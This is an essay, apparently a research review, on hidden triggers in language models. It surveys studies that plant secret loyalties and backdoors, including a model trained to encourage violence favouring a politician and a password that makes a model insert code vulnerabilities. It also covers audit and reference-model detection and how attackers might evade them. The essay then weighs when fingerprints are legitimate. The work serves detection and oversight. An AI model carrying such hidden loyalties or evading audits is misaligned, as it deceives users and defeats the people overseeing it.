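| 5 | Both the politician and what activates the loyalty | Excluded, because the auditor is now just asking for the behaviour |

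The three models gave 1,350 replies at the first three levels, and none revealed the loyalty. The highest rate at level 4 was five replies out of 30. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, did no better at the first three levels.

Even full knowledge didn't reliably identify the trained models. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger read the Petri conversations themselves and saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with the three trained models. But they also saw replies that looked loyal in 70% of the conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no such training. A small model may go along with an extreme user. An auditor without an unmodified copy for comparison could have accused an innocent developer.

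The experiment probably makes detection look somewhat harder than it would be for a loyalty that activates more often. These models activated less reliably with Petri than in the main test, so the auditors saw less of the behaviour. But the behaviour was blatant when it appeared. A loyalty that slightly favoured one company's products would be harder to recognise, even in a conversation where it was active.

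For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor in which a sentence about being fed up with a sunset made the model declare its love for the politician. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. Technically, this is the same kind of trigger and response pair as a fingerprint. The politician's name would give an inspector good reason to be suspicious, but a careful saboteur would have avoided this by choosing a harmless-looking response such as "hedgehog".

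### Why reading the training data worked better

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate each one from 1 to 5 by how concerning it was. They didn't tell it about the politician or the loyalty.

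| Harmful share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | How many of those were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

An auditor who questions the finished model has to guess what kind of user and request will trigger the loyalty. The training conversations contain the user, the request and the harmful reply together, so an auditor who reads them only has to notice one bad example to start an investigation.

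The numbers are very small, and they measure how many flagged conversations were harmful, not how many harmful conversations the monitor caught. A sample of 100 from the first mixture would contain 12 or 13 harmful conversations on average, so probably fewer than half of the harmful ones received the highest rating. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker may be able to plant a behaviour with data that looks innocent.

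Training data could be especially useful for checking a developer's claim that a hidden trigger is only a fingerprint. A list of odd questions with one-word answers looks nothing like thousands of conversations that encourage violence. However, outsiders rarely have a model's training data, and if the developer did share it, they would need some assurance that it was complete.

### Building a clean copy for comparison

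An inspector with the weights but not the training data could look for hidden behaviour by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one without that behaviour. Usually nobody outside the company has such a model, but Haselhorst and colleagues describe a way to build a substitute.

They start with a public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l(x)$ is a model's activity at layer $l$ when it has read the prompt $x$, the training makes this sum small:

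$$\sum_x \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns how the suspect normally works but not the hidden behaviour. The inspector then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and looks for the ones where their activity differs most.

The team tried this on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other teams. In all eight, prompts with the trigger stood out from ordinary prompts by about seven standard deviations or more. An inspector doesn't have the trigger, but related prompts can stand out too. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, those that only mentioned Harry Potter were six standard deviations above the average, and those expressing an obsession with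 a fictional series were 2.7 above it. These two results would bring an inspector close to identifying the trigger.

The method could help detect a hidden loyalty, which usually concerns a recognisable subject. The closest test case was a model that argued for redistributing wealth when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its trigger signal was the weakest of the eight models but still clear.

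Many fingerprints would be harder to find. A string of random characters isn't related to any subject, so there are no similar prompts to lead an inspector to it. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text. The method might also miss a fingerprint that marks every answer about health, because ordinary prompts include questions about health and the reference model would learn the mark along with everything else.

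An inspector might use this last effect to test a developer's explanation. If the developer revealed the declared triggers, the inspector could add them to the ordinary prompts so that the reference model learned the fingerprint too. Any large difference that remained would need another explanation. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't try this, and it would work only if the test prompts covered the subject of the undeclared trigger.

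They tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by training the Harry Potter model to resemble the public model internally. This weakened the signal, but it also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They tried this on only one backdoor, and all the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters. They warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

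A strong signal doesn't establish intent either. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two Chinese models and found that, on politically sensitive subjects, one model's chat version differed clearly from its version before chat training. They concluded that this kind of comparison can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of training.

Inspectors may also face the reverse problem of knowing what a model might do but not when. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known hidden behaviour, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

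### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better tools may overcome some of these failures, but there is a theoretical limit to what any tool can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that certain backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. This means that no test that runs in a practical amount of time can distinguish the altered model from one without a backdoor.

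In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm plants a backdoor and sells its secret to applicants, who can then get approved by making tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

One version of this backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. Anyone can add this backdoor to any classifier. The proof covers only inspectors who send the model inputs and read its outputs, however, and an inspector with the weights might notice the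 part that checks signatures.

With this design, someone who has seen many of the altered applications still can't make a new one. This would be useful in a fingerprint, because a developer could reveal a trigger in court without helping anybody produce another.

The second version remains hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It works for two simple types of model that begin with a large set of random numbers. The dishonest firm picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the model in the normal way on the normal data. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. For one type of model, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other, it amounts to finding a small structure hidden in random data.

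These results don't show that fingerprints or backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable. They concern classifiers, and the second proof applies to networks whose internal features are drawn at random, whereas a language model learns its features during training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through altered training data would probably be detectable. Microsoft's scanner can therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem, which rules out only an efficient test that works on every backdoor in every kind of model.

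In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) moves from doubt about altered training data to a proof about a related task, working out the rule that makes an input a trigger. Suppose an attacker plants a rule by training a model on 1,000 examples, some labelled as triggers and some not. A defender who has the weights and 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the attacker's training and get a model that recognises triggers about as reliably as the attacker's model responds to them. The attacker therefore could not have planted a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

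Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

Kaneko's result is a problem for developers who rely on a complicated rule to keep a fingerprint safe after many tests. It is less helpful to an outsider who has no examples and doesn't know whether a trigger exists. It also doesn't apply if an attacker writes a secret directly into the weights instead of teaching it through examples. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction of this kind by Draguns and colleagues.

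### What an inspector can establish

An inspector who finds a working trigger knows that the model has a hidden behaviour. The inspector can then try the trigger in different settings, including with tools that let the model send messages or run code. If the trigger never produces more than a harmless word, it is probably harmless in those settings. These tests don't reveal why somebody planted it, because the purpose depends on what people intend to do with the reply. An owner looking for stolen copies and a saboteur looking for compromised ones could use the same weights.

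A clean scan is more reassuring for some kinds of backdoor than for others. Suppose 1% of the models on a website contain a fixed-reply backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. If the scanner finds 88% of them and has no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If 1% of the models instead have a subtle loyalty that the scanner can't detect, the chance is still 1% after a clean result.

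If a developer says that a trigger is only a fingerprint, an inspector should accept this only with evidence from outside the model, and only for that trigger. A record of the trigger dated before its discovery could show that the developer didn't invent the explanation afterwards, but it couldn't show that the model has no other triggers.

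## Does a fingerprint count as a secret loyalty?

An inspector who knows every trigger in a model and what each one does still has to decide whether the developer was entitled to hide them. A fingerprint looks a lot like a secret loyalty because both are concealed and serve a particular party. Whether a fingerprint counts as one depends on the definition, and several were in use in 2026.

### What the definitions require

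In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), Kwon and colleagues say that a model has a secret loyalty if someone has "intentionally caused" it to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody discloses this loyalty to the people it affects, such as the model's users, operators and auditors, while the model is in normal use.

The abstract of their conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, leaves out the word "intentionally". It requires only that the model's outputs or actions advance the actor's interests without disclosure, so it can include accidental cases. In July 2025, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from.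 If that is right, the behaviour fits only the abstract's definition. The abstract's wording could also cover an inherent fingerprint, because a developer who quietly recognises its model by a natural quirk benefits from the model's outputs.

Some researchers use a narrower definition, in which the loyalty must also be hidden from the model's developer. A developer's own fingerprint can't meet that condition, but one that an employee planted for private purposes could.

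In information security, a system has integrity if nobody has tampered with it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this idea to AI, defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour.

| Definition | Clause | Does an ownership fingerprint meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Someone intentionally caused the behaviour | Yes |
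| Kwon and colleagues | It advances a specific actor's interests | Disputed |
| Kwon and colleagues | It is an orientation of the model | Disputed |
| Kwon and colleagues | Affected parties don't know about it | Yes if the developer stays silent; unclear if it announces the fingerprint but hides the triggers |
| Narrower definition | The developer doesn't know about it | No, unless an insider planted it |
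| Banerjee and Aarne | The modification is secret or unauthorised | Yes, because it is secret |
| Banerjee and Aarne | It could compromise the model's behaviour | Arguably, if stray responses reach users |

The clause about disclosure is unclear because a developer can reveal that a fingerprint exists without revealing its triggers. Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with overt ones, such as instructions in a model spec, the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Mentioning fingerprints there would make the practice overt, but the triggers would still be secret. The definition also doesn't specify whether telling auditors but not users is enough.

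The narrower definition has a similar gap. Suppose one firm publishes a fingerprinted model and a second firm fine-tunes it into a medical assistant. The second firm developed the product its customers use, but may not know about the fingerprint.

Taken literally, the "or" in Banerjee and Aarne's definition makes any hidden fingerprint a possible breach of integrity, even if the developer's board approved it. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude an approved fingerprint, but it would also exclude a model that the developer had secretly trained to recommend its own products, because the developer would have authorised that too. Banerjee and Aarne probably weren't thinking of either case, because the attackers they list are states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations, not the developer acting as a company.

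### Does a fixed reply advance anyone's interests?

When a stolen model answers "Deutsch", its developer gains evidence against the thief. On a causal reading of Kwon and colleagues' definition, this makes the fingerprint a secret loyalty, because the developer trained the model to give that reply for the developer's benefit and does benefit from it. Kwon and colleagues also seem to accept very simple behaviour as a secret loyalty, since their research agenda mentions a specific token or a password as possible triggers and a fixed output as a possible action.

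On a stricter reading, the model must be oriented towards the principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a standard backdoor as "an executed reflex", whereas a secretly loyal model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and be disposed to advance those interests in different situations. A fingerprint doesn't require this, since a model can learn to answer "Deutsch" without representing who owns it.

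Suppose the developer sells the model and the list of fingerprints to a rival. The reply now helps the rival, even though the model's weights haven't changed. By contrast, Lamerton and Roger's models, which encouraged violence that would benefit one politician, would keep favouring that politician whoever owned them. A fingerprint benefits whoever holds the list and the rights to the model, so it is odd to call the fingerprint an orientation of the model.

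However, the stricter reading also excludes behaviour that hardly anyone would excuse. Another simple action that Kwon and colleagues describe is inserting a specific vulnerability into code. A model could learn to do this when given a password, without any internal representation of the foreign government that plans to exploit the vulnerability. If the government sold the password, the buyer would benefit instead. Anyone who accepts a fingerprint on the grounds that the model has no inner orientation would have to accept this backdoor too.

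The stricter reading still helps in choosing detection methods, since an inspector who searches a model for signs of a favoured principal would probably miss a fixed reply. But that reading doesn't help in deciding which hidden behaviours a developer may plant.

### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. The first, breadth of activation, runs from models that respond only to a narrow trigger, such as a password, to models that assess every interaction for opportunities to help their principal. The second, breadth of action, runs from one fixed action to whatever the model judges would help the principal most.

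Most ownership fingerprints are at the narrow end of both scales, because one question triggers one reply. Some newer designs activate more broadly. CTCC reacts to any conversation that follows a certain rule, and a subject-based watermark can affect every answer about health. But these models don't look for chances to help the developer, and the triggered behavior is still a set phrase or a statistical pattern.

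A password that makes a coding model insert one particular security flaw would be narrow on both scales, like "Deutsch". Banerjee and Aarne imagine such an attack, where the passphrase could be a unique variable name or a random string. Fingerprint designers have used both as triggers. Biased product advice would be broader on both scales, because the model would have to recognise many kinds of question and fit its recommendation to each one.

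The scales therefore measure how much the designer leaves to the model's judgement, not how much harm the behaviour does. The scales are useful for planning research. According to Kwon and colleagues, early work shows that narrow secret loyalties are feasible, but whether current methods can produce broader ones is an open question. But a fingerprint's position on the scales can't show that it is legitimate, since a harmful backdoor can have the same position.

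### Six criteria and four cases

Anyone who wants to permit fingerprints but forbid secret loyalties needs another way to separate them. Six possible criteria are easier to compare if we apply them to four mechanisms that a developer might hide in a model:

- An ownership fingerprint makes every copy answer "Deutsch" to the question about Germany.
- A licensee fingerprint gives each customer's copy different replies, so that the developer can trace a leak.
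- A disabling trigger makes a stolen copy stop working.
- A self-favouring trigger makes the model recommend the developer's products when users ask what to buy.

If the disabling trigger is a secret message from the developer, it would normally disable the model only in the conversation that contains it, because a language model starts each new conversation from the same weights. To disable the whole service, the trigger would have to appear in all the thief's traffic, as a date after the licence expires might. Alternatively, the model could refuse to work unless each request contained a secret key that only licensed operators have.

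Many researchers accept ownership and licensee fingerprints, and few people would defend secretly biased advice. The disabling trigger is harder to judge, because it protects the developer's property by cutting off everyone who depends on the copy. A good criterion should therefore permit the two fingerprints, forbid the biased advice, and provide a sensible basis for judging the disabling trigger. These starting judgements could be wrong, and some people reject all four mechanisms.

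The table shows whether a developer could meet each criterion and still have a mechanism that works.

| Criterion | Ownership fingerprint | Licensee fingerprint | Disabling trigger | Self-favouring advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure to users | No | No | No | Partly, as open promotion |
| Disclosure of the practice but not the trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the notice can be vague |
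| Disclosure to an accountable party | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless that party must reject it | Yes, unless that party must reject it |
| Acceptable to those affected if they knew | Yes | Yes, if licensees can contest an accusation | Only if it spares innocent users | No |
| Harmless and bounded response | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Authorisation by the developer as an institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

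Only two criteria separate both fingerprints from the biased advice on their own: acceptability, and whether the response is harmless and bounded. Disclosing the practice, or disclosing the triggers to an accountable party, separates them only if there is also a rule about which responses to allow. Authorisation doesn't separate them at all.

### Telling people that a secret exists

Full disclosure to users destroys a fingerprint, because thieves can be users too, but it doesn't necessarily stop biased advice. A company can openly say that its assistant recommends its own products, and some people will still follow the recommendations, though they would at least know about the bias. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI loyalty* that a loyal system's designers should minimise conflicts of interest as well as disclose them, and should put users' interests first.

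Disclosing the practice but not the trigger is a more promising compromise, and it has a parallel in legal theory. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) traces the distinction between deep and shallow secrets to a 1988 book by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance but not what anyone said there, the content of the meeting is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, its content is a deep secret.

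Scheppele considers deep secrets presumptively unjust because people can't protect themselves against a secret they have no reason to suspect, however careful or clever they are. People who know a secret exists can at least decide whether to look into it. Her examples are disputes between private parties, which makes them relevant to software licences. A company that knows its licensed model contains fingerprints can ask for guarantees, negotiate a lower price or choose another supplier. Pozen adds that deep secrets don't always involve bad faith, and gives the example of a surprise birthday party. But the host keeps that secret for the guest's benefit, while a developer doesn't plant a fingerprint for the licensee's benefit.

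The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson apply the distinction to governments. In their view, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), Thompson calls for "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) contains another argument for shallow secrets. A government can't expect citizens to leave classified information alone if they don't know that any information is classified. Similarly, a licence can't require a company to leave fingerprints in place without revealing that the model may contain some.

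The main weakness of this criterion is that a notice can be vague. A notice saying "This model contains undisclosed behaviours that protect our business interests" would cover all four mechanisms. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) raises a similar objection to Gutmann and Thompson's rule. Explaining why a secret is necessary can give part of it away, so the people keeping the secret get to decide how much explanation is safe, and they may offer only very general reasons. Sagar's example is the budget of the American intelligence agencies. The constitution requires a public account of government spending, but for half a century the government had refused requests for even the most general information about this budget.

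Sagar's objection has less force against fingerprints, because a developer can be specific without helping a thief much. It could announce that every trigger produces a short fixed text and does nothing else. Careful thieves already assume that a stolen model contains such triggers. If the criterion requires the notice to describe the response this way, it can separate fingerprints from biased advice, but only because it then includes part of the requirement that the response be harmless and bounded.

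A developer might prefer to announce that any of its models may contain fingerprints, without saying which ones do. American agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) defends such responses if the public can debate the legitimate grounds for them and there are procedural checks. On that view, a "may contain" notice could be acceptable if it described the possible fingerprint responses and someone could check them.

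### Would the people affected accept it?

The idea of testing a secret by imagining its publication goes back to Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The test applies to the principle, so it doesn't rule out every secret act. A principle that passes may still be wrong for other reasons.

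In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to annex a small neighbour that lies between two parts of its territory. It can't announce its principle, because the small states would unite against it. Kant takes this need for secrecy as a sign that the principle is unjust. Biased advice seems to fail the same test, since a developer who announced "we recommend our own products while appearing neutral" would lose the trust that the plan depends on.

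Whether a fingerprint passes depends on how generally we state the principle. "We answer 'Deutsch' to this question so that we can recognise our model" would fail, because announcing it would let thieves block the trigger. But developers can say publicly "We put secret marks in our models to recognise stolen copies" without making the marks useless, so that version would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a police operation against the mafia, which isn't unjust just because the police can't announce the date.

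The fingerprint passes Kant's publicity test if the principle behind it is stated more generally, but biased advice can pass the same way. A company that builds biased advice into its model could easily make public the principle that "a company may design its products to support its business." Kant gives no rule for deciding how general the principle should be.

The test can also be less reliable when applied to the powerful. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible power could announce that he would punish rebellion with death, because the announcement wouldn't defeat his purpose. A developer whose customers had nowhere else to go could likewise announce that its advice was biased and lose very little.

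The philosopher David Luban suggests a way to improve the test. If publicity would defeat a plan, that should count against the plan only if people would resist it at least partly for morally justified reasons. Users who learned about the biased advice would have such a reason, because they had asked for help with their own decisions. A thief who learned about the fingerprint would resist it too, but only to keep using a stolen model.

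Luban's suggestion also gives plausible answers in the other two cases. An honest licensee might object to a licensee fingerprint for fear of being falsely accused. The developer could address this justified worry by allowing an independent check before taking action. A disabling trigger is harder to defend. A hospital might unknowingly have bought a service that ran on a stolen model, and its patients would have good reason to object if the service suddenly stopped.

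The improved criterion sorts the cases correctly, but only when combined with a separate theory of which objections are justified. For advice, the law of agency provides part of that theory. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the law requires an agent to act loyally for the client and forbids it from exploiting gaps in the client's instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the client's consent.

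Aguirre and colleagues observed in 2020 that no such requirement applied to AI systems, many of which "subtly benefit their creators (or funders) at the expense of users". Biased advice fits that description. A fingerprint response such as "Deutsch" also benefits the creator, but normally not at the user's expense.

Thompson also defends secrecy by appealing to consent, arguing that citizens might well agree to some policies that publicity would undermine. He adds that the secrecy must be necessary. This condition favours the licensee fingerprint, which monitors paying customers, over marks aimed at thieves, because tracing a leak requires a secret difference between copies, whereas an open test can often provide evidence of theft.

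In her book *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok treats secrecy as neutral in itself but presumes that lying is wrong unless it is justified. She expects more justification for secrecy when the people keeping the secret have power over others. On this view, a company whose model runs in hospitals and government offices would need to justify its fingerprints more fully than a student who marks a small model before publishing it. Bok's presumption against lying would apply if a developer told a licensee that a fingerprinted model contains no hidden triggers, but not if the developer simply didn't mention the fingerprint.

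Some philosophers have defended deeper secrecy. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that an action can be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. For example, some practices are harmless while rare but would do harm if everyone felt free to adopt them.

This argument is a weak justification for a developer to say nothing about fingerprints. Fingerprints do give saboteurs a better excuse as they become more common, but many research groups already publish fingerprinting methods, so one company's silence would do little to keep the practice rare. Silence would also prevent the company's licensees from deciding whether to accept a marked model.

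### Who checks the secret, and who authorises it?

If the developer gave its list of triggers and responses to an auditor, the auditor could easily tell odd one-word answers from product recommendations. But if the auditor only had to keep the list on file, biased advice would meet the criterion as easily as a fingerprint. Besides the list, the auditor needs a standard for judging mechanisms and the power to reject those that fail it.

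Sagar objects more generally to relying on overseers who work in secret. He argues that this "shifts rather than resolves the threat of abuse", because the public can't tell whether the overseers are doing their job. Overseers also depend on the people they oversee for information. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned about a programme of wiretapping without warrants only after news organisations revealed it.

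An auditor of AI models would have the same problem, because a list of ten triggers doesn't show whether there is an eleventh. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reviews several remedies for this problem in state oversight, including committees with opposition members, panels of independent experts, and a second group that the first can refer cases to. AI model audits could similarly let licensees nominate one of the auditors. This would make collusion less likely, but the auditors still couldn't prove that the list was complete.

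Authorisation by the developer as an institution also helps guard against an insider who plants a trigger for private purposes. Kwon and colleagues include an executive at an AI company among the possible principals of a secret loyalty, and they recommend strict controls on access to the training process, even for executives. A recorded company decision would help distinguish an official fingerprint from an executive's private backdoor.

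But a company can authorise biased advice through the same procedure. The criterion works for fingerprints only if anything the company approves counts as legitimate, which would make approved biased advice legitimate too. The narrower definition of secret loyalty has the same weakness, because a developer can't hide its own policy from itself.

*The People’s Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues that citizens can authorise decisions without knowing their content, but only within limits that the citizens themselves have set. A licensee can similarly agree to triggers without knowing what they are, if the contract restricts them to producing short, harmless replies. The developer's board can approve a particular trigger within those limits, but it can't consent to the limits on the licensee's behalf.

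### What can the response do?

The requirement for a harmless and bounded response is the easiest to apply once an inspector has the trigger. A short fixed reply does nothing by itself. A fingerprint that identifies a licensee may lead to serious consequences for whoever leaked the model, but only through a later investigation in which the licensee can defend itself. Biased advice, by contrast, can cost users money directly, and there is no fixed limit to what the model may say to persuade them.

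A disabling trigger can do a lot of damage even if its response is simple. Discounting damage to a thief again raises the question of who has a justified complaint, and it assumes that the trigger affects only thieves.

Li and Kim tested a related mechanism called SudoLM, which withholds certain knowledge unless the request contains a secret key. Their version performed substantially worse than the original study had reported. In one test, they restricted access to a tenth of 200 invented author profiles, and the model frequently blocked legitimate requests as well. If a disabling trigger had the same fault, it would shut out paying customers.

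A harmless response isn't enough to make a hidden trigger legitimate. A saboteur's "hedgehog" trigger would meet this criterion too, and even a harmless word can become dangerous if software acts on it. The criterion also covers only the triggers the inspector knows about, so it is most useful when combined with a public notice of the permitted responses and an independent check of the declared triggers.

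### Should anyone legitimise a backdoor?

Some people would reject this whole exercise because they think nobody should legitimise backdoors, a view Li and Kim dispute. They point out that backdoors have long been used for attacks, and worry that accepting "positive" ones will make malicious ones easier to plant.

In reply, Li and Kim replace the label "positive backdoor" with "Secret Alignment", which they think makes it easier to describe threats and measure results. But in AI research, "alignment" usually means making a model behave as people intend, so the new name could sound at least as reassuring as the old one.

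The new name doesn't address the worry about normalising backdoors either, because published methods can help saboteurs whatever researchers call them. A complete ban would have the advantage that an inspector who found a hidden trigger could treat it as evidence of wrongdoing without assessing the developer's motives, since no legitimate model would contain one. The ban wouldn't make undetectable backdoors easier to find, but it would remove the most convenient excuse for those that inspectors do find.

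The ban's main drawback would be that leaks become harder to trace, since developers could still use inherent fingerprints to look for stolen models. A supporter of the ban would have to accept this drawback or make an exception for licensees who had agreed to receive marked copies.

Li and Kim also discuss the view that developers should protect their models with cryptography and system controls instead of hidden triggers. They agree that these can give stronger guarantees, but expect developers to use triggers anyway because they are cheaper or easier to add. This explains why the practice will probably continue, but doesn't show that it is justified. They also overlook a better argument for fingerprints, which is that access controls on a developer's computers no longer help once a thief has taken the weights.

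More useful is their presumption that protective triggers are insecure until tested. They would test six properties:

- effectiveness, or whether the trigger works
- harmlessness, or whether the model otherwise behaves normally
- persistence through later training
- efficiency, meaning how much data and computing the method requires
- robustness against attempts to bypass it
- reliability, which covers risks and side effects in actual use

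They also argue that success on a single benchmark is not enough, because a trigger that works under narrow test conditions can still fail after further fine-tuning or a deliberate attack.

This presumption concerns whether a trigger works, while Scheppele's presumption against deep secrets concerns whether hiding it is fair. A developer could satisfy either one and fail the other. For example, a well-tested trigger for biased advice would be reliable but unjust, and a fully announced fingerprint might still respond to the wrong questions, as Li and Kim's copy of Instructional Fingerprinting did.

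The argument from necessity connects the two presumptions. A developer who asks licensees to accept a secret because it protects the model has to show that it does. If thieves can easily suppress the fingerprint, or it could lead to accusations against innocent licensees, the developer loses its main reason for keeping the secret.

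## How were hidden marks and locks in maps, printers and software judged?

Publishers and manufacturers hid things in their products long before language models existed. Map traps and printer dots only helped trace copies. Sony BMG's music CDs, some business software and, according to the hackers who examined them, a Polish company's trains contained code that restricted what customers could do. All five secrets eventually became public, so there is a record of how courts, regulators and the public reacted.

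### Invented streets and telephone listings

Two accurate maps of the same town look alike, so a map maker can't prove copying by pointing to similarities. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can you spot a town that isn't?* describes how American map makers, when they still drew maps by hand, invented places to catch copycats. An invented road is called a trap street. One publisher's street maps contained about 200 traps.

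Telephone companies did the same with invented subscribers. Rural Telephone Service, a company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, a publisher of regional directories, and Feist took them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1991) noted that four of those were fictitious. Feist could not have found those four through independent research, so they were evidence of copying.

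Rural's trap exposed the copying, but Rural still lost. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had ruled for Rural. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and the Court found an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers too unoriginal to protect as a collection. A developer with a perfect fingerprint could also lose if the law or the licence allowed what the rival did.

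A New York case a year later dealt with the false entries themselves. Nester's published a guide for taxi drivers that listed which building numbers were near which cross streets. It included some "obscure and erroneous" entries to detect copying. Its author also rounded most building numbers, partly to detect copying and partly to make them easier to remember. A rival, Hagstrom, bought many copies of the guide, published its own in 1988, and conceded for the purposes of the case that it had copied address listings.

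Nester's suggested that the invented numbers deserved the strong protection that copyright gives to fiction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York disagreed in *Nester's Map & Guide Corp. v. Hagstrom Map Co.* (1992), reasoning that if false facts counted as fiction, nobody could safely copy true facts from a book, because a false one might be among them. The traps therefore gave Nester's no additional rights over its guide. Nester's still won on the address section, because its author had used judgement in choosing the cross streets and assigning numbers to them, and Hagstrom had copied those choices.

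A map trap gives every reader a small piece of false information without their agreement. The court didn't criticise Nester's for this, and observed that the listings were accurate enough for drivers to find the address. Yet in 1991 the same court had permanently banned Nester's from using the word "official" in the guide's title, after Hagstrom complained that the word was false or misleading. A false word on the cover could influence what people bought, whereas a slightly wrong building number delayed a driver by a few seconds at most. Nobody had asked the court to rule on behalf of a misled driver, though, so its tolerance of the traps doesn't amount to considered approval.

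Map traps are the closest of the five precedents to an ownership fingerprint, but the two differ in how owners check for them and how they affect honest users. A map shows the same false street to everyone, so a publisher only has to buy the rival's map and look at the right spot. A developer has to send the trigger to a running service, whose operator can record and block it. Hardly anyone will type a trigger made of random characters, so such a fingerprint deceives fewer people than a trap street does. But a driver who can't find a street will notice the mistake, while a program that receives "hedgehog" from a model may pass it on.

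Some fingerprints plant false facts, such as details about novels that don't exist. These are much more like trap streets. The best-known invented town is Agloe, which a map company placed in rural New York State. As the story is usually told, the company later saw Agloe on a map by its competitor Rand McNally and suspected copying. Rand McNally replied that the Agloe General Store stood there. The store's owners had taken the name from the first company's map. A planted fact about a novel could similarly spread to websites, and from there to the training data of an innocent developer's model.

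### Yellow dots on the printed page

Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page. The dots are nearly invisible on white paper, but show up under blue light and magnification. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, collected test pages from printer owners and decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers.

The dots formed a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeated across the page. Each column stood for a number in binary, with a dot for 1 and a blank for 0. The top row and first column were for catching reading errors. The remaining columns gave the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. Investigators could take the serial number to the manufacturer or the shop that sold the printer and ask who had bought it.

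The dots were meant to catch counterfeiters. The US Secret Service, which investigates forged banknotes, acknowledged an arrangement with some manufacturers. But the printers marked party invitations and political leaflets as well as forged money, and the people who printed them did not know their pages could be traced. The EFF warned that governments could use the dots to identify dissidents, and that no American law prevented this.

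Governments did very little about the hidden printer dots. In 2008, the European Commission replied to a member of the European Parliament that no specific law covered the practice, although it might violate the right to privacy. Manufacturers kept printing the dots. In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden found them on pages from many brands of printer and released software that hides the real pattern by adding more dots.

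The dots attracted wide attention in 2017, when *The Intercept*, a news site, published scans of a classified report that Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. Outsiders read the time of printing from the dots on the scans. According to the FBI's affidavit, NSA records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the news site. The case therefore doesn't show that investigators needed the dots, although people often say that the dots gave her away.

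A fingerprint that identifies which licensee leaked a model resembles these dots, because both trace a copy to a particular holder. But the dots mark everything a person prints, and someone using a library printer had no chance to ask about them beforehand. A fingerprint normally marks the model and leaves no trace in a user's essay or letter. The licensee it can trace is a business that signed a contract and could have asked about marks first.

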